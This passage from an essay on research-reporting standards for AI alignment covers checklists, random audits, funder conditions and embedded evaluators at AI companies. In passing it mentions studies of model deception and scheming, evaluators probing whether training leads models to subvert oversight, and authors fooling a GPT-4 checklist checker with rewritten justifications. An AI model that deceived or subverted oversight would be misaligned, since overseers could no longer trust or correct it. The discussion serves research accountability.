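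Alignment researchers can publish without an editor. They post preprints, which are papers put online without waiting for peer review. Companies publish studies on their own websites, along with system cards, the reports that accompany new models. No journal editor could have made Anthropic qualify the phrase "without degrading capabilities" in its public summary. Conferences have reviewers, but each conference controls only the papers it accepts. A standard would therefore probably need several enforcers.

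### Who could require it?

Conferences are the closest equivalent to medical journals. NeurIPS rejects submissions that lack its checklist but generally accepts "no" as an answer, so it enforces completing the checklist more than following it. For efficacy claims, it could also reject papers that don't state how many training runs the team started or what information the grader had. Navaie would go further and make ECAISA's requirements for safety claims a condition of acceptance.

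Someone would have to check the answers. In the *BMJ Open* trial, this took 87 minutes per manuscript. At that rate, checking all 1,809 main-track papers at EMNLP 2025 would take about 2,600 hours, or a year and a half of one person's working time. Limiting the checks to efficacy claims would greatly reduce the work.

A language model could do a first pass at checking papers against the standard. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* describes a NeurIPS 2024 test of this, in which authors volunteered 234 papers for GPT-4 to check. In a later survey, more than 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, but there were only 78 responses. Of 52 respondents who described problems, 20 said it was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict.

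**Funders** could make the checklist a condition of their grants. Navaie also suggests that they spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on teams that try to refute prominent claims. Casper and Mindermann (2026) give the general idea some support in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors. They write that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability, but the report doesn't bind any funder.

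Grant conditions wouldn't apply to research that a company funds itself, but a grant could sometimes pay an outside team to verify it. For example, Gemma-2-2B is an open model, so an outside team could retrain it with Anthropic's winning deception method at very little cost. The team couldn't do the same for OpenAI's study, because OpenAI didn't name the model.

Regulators have more power over companies, but their current rules address a different problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes three examples. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. California's SB 53 requires developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic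 risk from internal use of their models. None of these provisions requires a paper on an alignment method to say how many runs failed. Navaie wants codes of practice, technical standards and purchasing rules to include requirements for research evidence, but thinks regulation would be too slow to rely on alone.

### Evaluators inside companies

Charnock and colleagues' September 2026 paper mainly proposes embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators would work inside a company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Model alignment is one of three areas the assessments would cover from the start. Evaluators could examine checkpoints saved during training and stress-test new alignment methods before the company relied on them. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and the company could redact sensitive information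 but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

This would help with the facts that papers leave out. In the assessment of OpenAI's scheming result above, the answer to six signalling questions is "no information", including whether the grader could tell the models apart. An evaluator who could read the training logs and the grader's instructions could probably answer most of them.

Companies have started to try this. In March 2026 one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic and found several previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitored its AI agents. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups in November. One of them,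 Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to investigate, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot closest to a risk-of-bias assessment, a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture behaviours such as deception.

It is too early to know how much these evaluators will be able to see and disclose. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. When METR and another group, Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work.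 NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the new pilot also appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers should at least learn what Apollo couldn't examine.

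The pilots cover models and company practices, and nobody has asked the evaluators to appraise individual papers. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a design in which evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, and this design would suit an efficacy claim well.

### Is it too early, and who would pay?

A young field may not know yet what it should standardise. Navaie accepts that preregistration and heavy demands for proof might slow innovation or deter exploratory research, and says this needs empirical study. ECAISA addresses the problem by setting light requirements for exploratory work. A reporting checklist is also less restrictive than it may sound, because a team with an unusual method can still report how many runs it made. An alignment standard could be revised, as CONSORT has been in three major revisions since 1996, so an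 early version wouldn't have to be right about everything.

The objection is stronger against a risk-of-bias tool, which has to specify which flaws matter. Medical researchers can at least consult meta-epidemiological studies, though these have problems. Alignment researchers seem to have no comparable studies. Such studies would be hard to do while papers omit the facts needed to sort them by flaw, which is a reason to start with disclosure.

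Small teams would find some requirements harder to meet than large companies would. Navaie warns that these requirements could entrench organisations that already have computing power and privileged access to models, and proposes replication funding, shared testing software, computing credits and help with preparing code for release. The draft checklist costs less to complete than ECAISA because a team that trained only one model just has to say so. A good answer to question 1.4 costs more because it requires several runs, which is easy for a method that trains in half an hour but not for a 70-billion-parameter model. A conference that required disclosure for acceptance would therefore be fairer to small teams than one that required a low-risk rating.

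A company that complies alone may also fall behind its rivals while it pays for documentation and hostile replication. Navaie calls this a coordination failure. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar penalty for voluntarily hosting evaluators, whose findings can embarrass the company or expose it to legal action, while companies that refuse avoid these risks.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. So Anthropic's commitment didn't leave it isolated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that its pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. If so, companies may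 match each other's promises more readily than they carry them out.

The reporting checklist should delay publication only slightly, because the team already has most of the facts. Independent replication before publication could take much longer, so a rule that applied to every company would matter more for replication than for the checklist.

### Could authors fake compliance?

Some authors at EMNLP completed their checklists carelessly. Language models make such carelessness easy to hide, because they can write a plausible justification for every item. The developers of the NeurIPS checklist assistant posed as a dishonest author to test whether it could be gamed. GPT-4, the model checking the answers, became significantly more lenient when they used AI to rewrite the justifications, and fabricated justifications could raise the scores. A 2026 model would probably be a better checker, but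 authors could also use 2026 models to write their justifications.

Asking for facts that can be checked against records helps prevent gaming. A language model can write "we took care to minimise bias" for any paper. It can just as easily write "we started ten runs and two collapsed", but someone can compare that claim with the training logs. This deters false statements only if there is a realistic chance that someone will check.

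ECAISA has seven measures against gaming, each with gaps:

| Measure | How it works | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Random spot audits | Conferences and funders check a random sample of papers and projects against the files they describe | False statements in papers outside the sample |
| Verification by lottery | Outsiders repeat or attack a random share of safety claims | Claims that authors present as less important than they are |
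| Hashes | Authors publish a hash of each key file | Files that were false from the start |
| Public corrections | Anyone can report an error, and the authors' response stays on record | Errors that only insiders could notice |
| Logged secrecy | The committee that decides what to withhold publishes its log | A poor reason that sounds convincing |
| Minimum content for red-team reports | Authors state the threat, the limits on the attackers and what counted as success, and publish a summary | Half-hearted attacks |
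| Disclosure of unequal access | Authors list the models, computing power and tests that outsiders can't get | Results that outsiders still can't check |

Navaie doesn't claim these would eliminate gaming, and accepts that a rich organisation could produce convincing but hollow evidence of compliance. No one has yet tested whether any of the seven reduces false statements in alignment papers.

### Spot audits and lotteries

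The two random checks catch different problems. In a spot audit, someone compares an accepted paper with its code, data and logs. An auditor of the deception study might find that the team had started ten runs but reported six. In verification by lottery, an outside team repeats the experiment or looks for conditions under which the result fails. It might find that the benefit disappears with new training runs, even though the paper reported the original runs accurately. Because papers are chosen at random, authors can't avoid either check by keeping their work uncontroversial.

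Suppose that a conference audits 10% of papers and an audit always catches a false statement. An author makes a false statement in each of five papers. The chance that the conference audits none of them is 0.9⁵, so:

chance of getting caught at least once = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With one such paper, the chance of detection is only 10%. If audits miss half of all false statements, the chance of detection over five papers falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the conference audits 30% of papers and misses nothing, it rises to 83%. Navaie suggests independently verifying a larger share of the claims that companies or governments use to justify deployment or policy, which would focus the effort where errors would do the most harm.

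Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the chance of getting caught. Navaie recommends that organisers publish the aggregate results of the audits, but doesn't specify a penalty for an author who fails one. If the worst outcome is a quiet correction, a 41% risk may not deter anyone. Withdrawing the paper would be a stronger deterrent, but organisers would first have to distinguish false statements from honest mistakes.

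A company could also escape the lottery by putting its strongest claims in a lower tier, because the draw includes only the top two tiers. Navaie argues that the lottery prevents this, but reviewers would have to assign the tier themselves to close the loophole. They should also make sure that verifiers don't simply reuse the authors' grading instructions, since that could reproduce a biased result.

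Evaluators could make unannounced visits to companies, as Charnock and colleagues note inspectors already do in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene. Surprise makes it harder for a company to prepare evidence that flatters it, but the company may have to arrange access at short notice or even pause a training run. Charnock and colleagues think surprise adds less where a company would struggle to manipulate the evidence in advance. This might be true of training logs with published hashes, so evaluators could often inspect those by appointment.

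### A trial of the standard itself

Navaie proposes that a conference, funder or laboratory adopt ECAISA for one group of projects and compare them with a control group under existing rules. The plan doesn't specify random assignment. If teams could choose their group, careful teams would probably volunteer for the stricter rules, and their papers might have been better anyway.

A conference could avoid this by randomising submissions that make an efficacy claim. In one arm, authors would have to complete the draft checklist, and a trained checker would return papers with missing items. The other arm would follow the usual rules. The organisers should assign whole research groups to one arm or the other, since a group with a paper in each would probably apply what it learned from the checklist to both.

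The main outcome should be the share of papers that correctly state three facts: how many training runs the team started, how it chose the checkpoint, and what the grader knew. This is better than counting completed items, which are easy to fake. Assessors would check the papers against the teams' logs, without seeing the checklists or knowing which arm a paper was in. They would also assess rejected papers, so that nobody had to invent scores for them, as happened in the *BMJ Open* trial.

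If 30% of papers normally state all three facts correctly, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% at the usual 5% significance level requires:

papers per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90

Assigning whole groups would increase this somewhat. The 30% is a guess that a short pilot could replace with a measured figure. Teams would also have to share their logs, and if they knew this before writing their papers, even teams in the control arm might report more carefully than usual.

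Better reporting wouldn't prove that the alignment methods worked better. To test whether the standard leads to sounder claims, outsiders could retrain the models from a random subset of papers in each arm, grade the answers blind and measure how much of the reported benefit remains. For this outcome, a funder should run the trial and randomise projects when it awards grants, because by the time a paper reaches a conference, the team has already chosen its baseline, trained its models and graded the answers.
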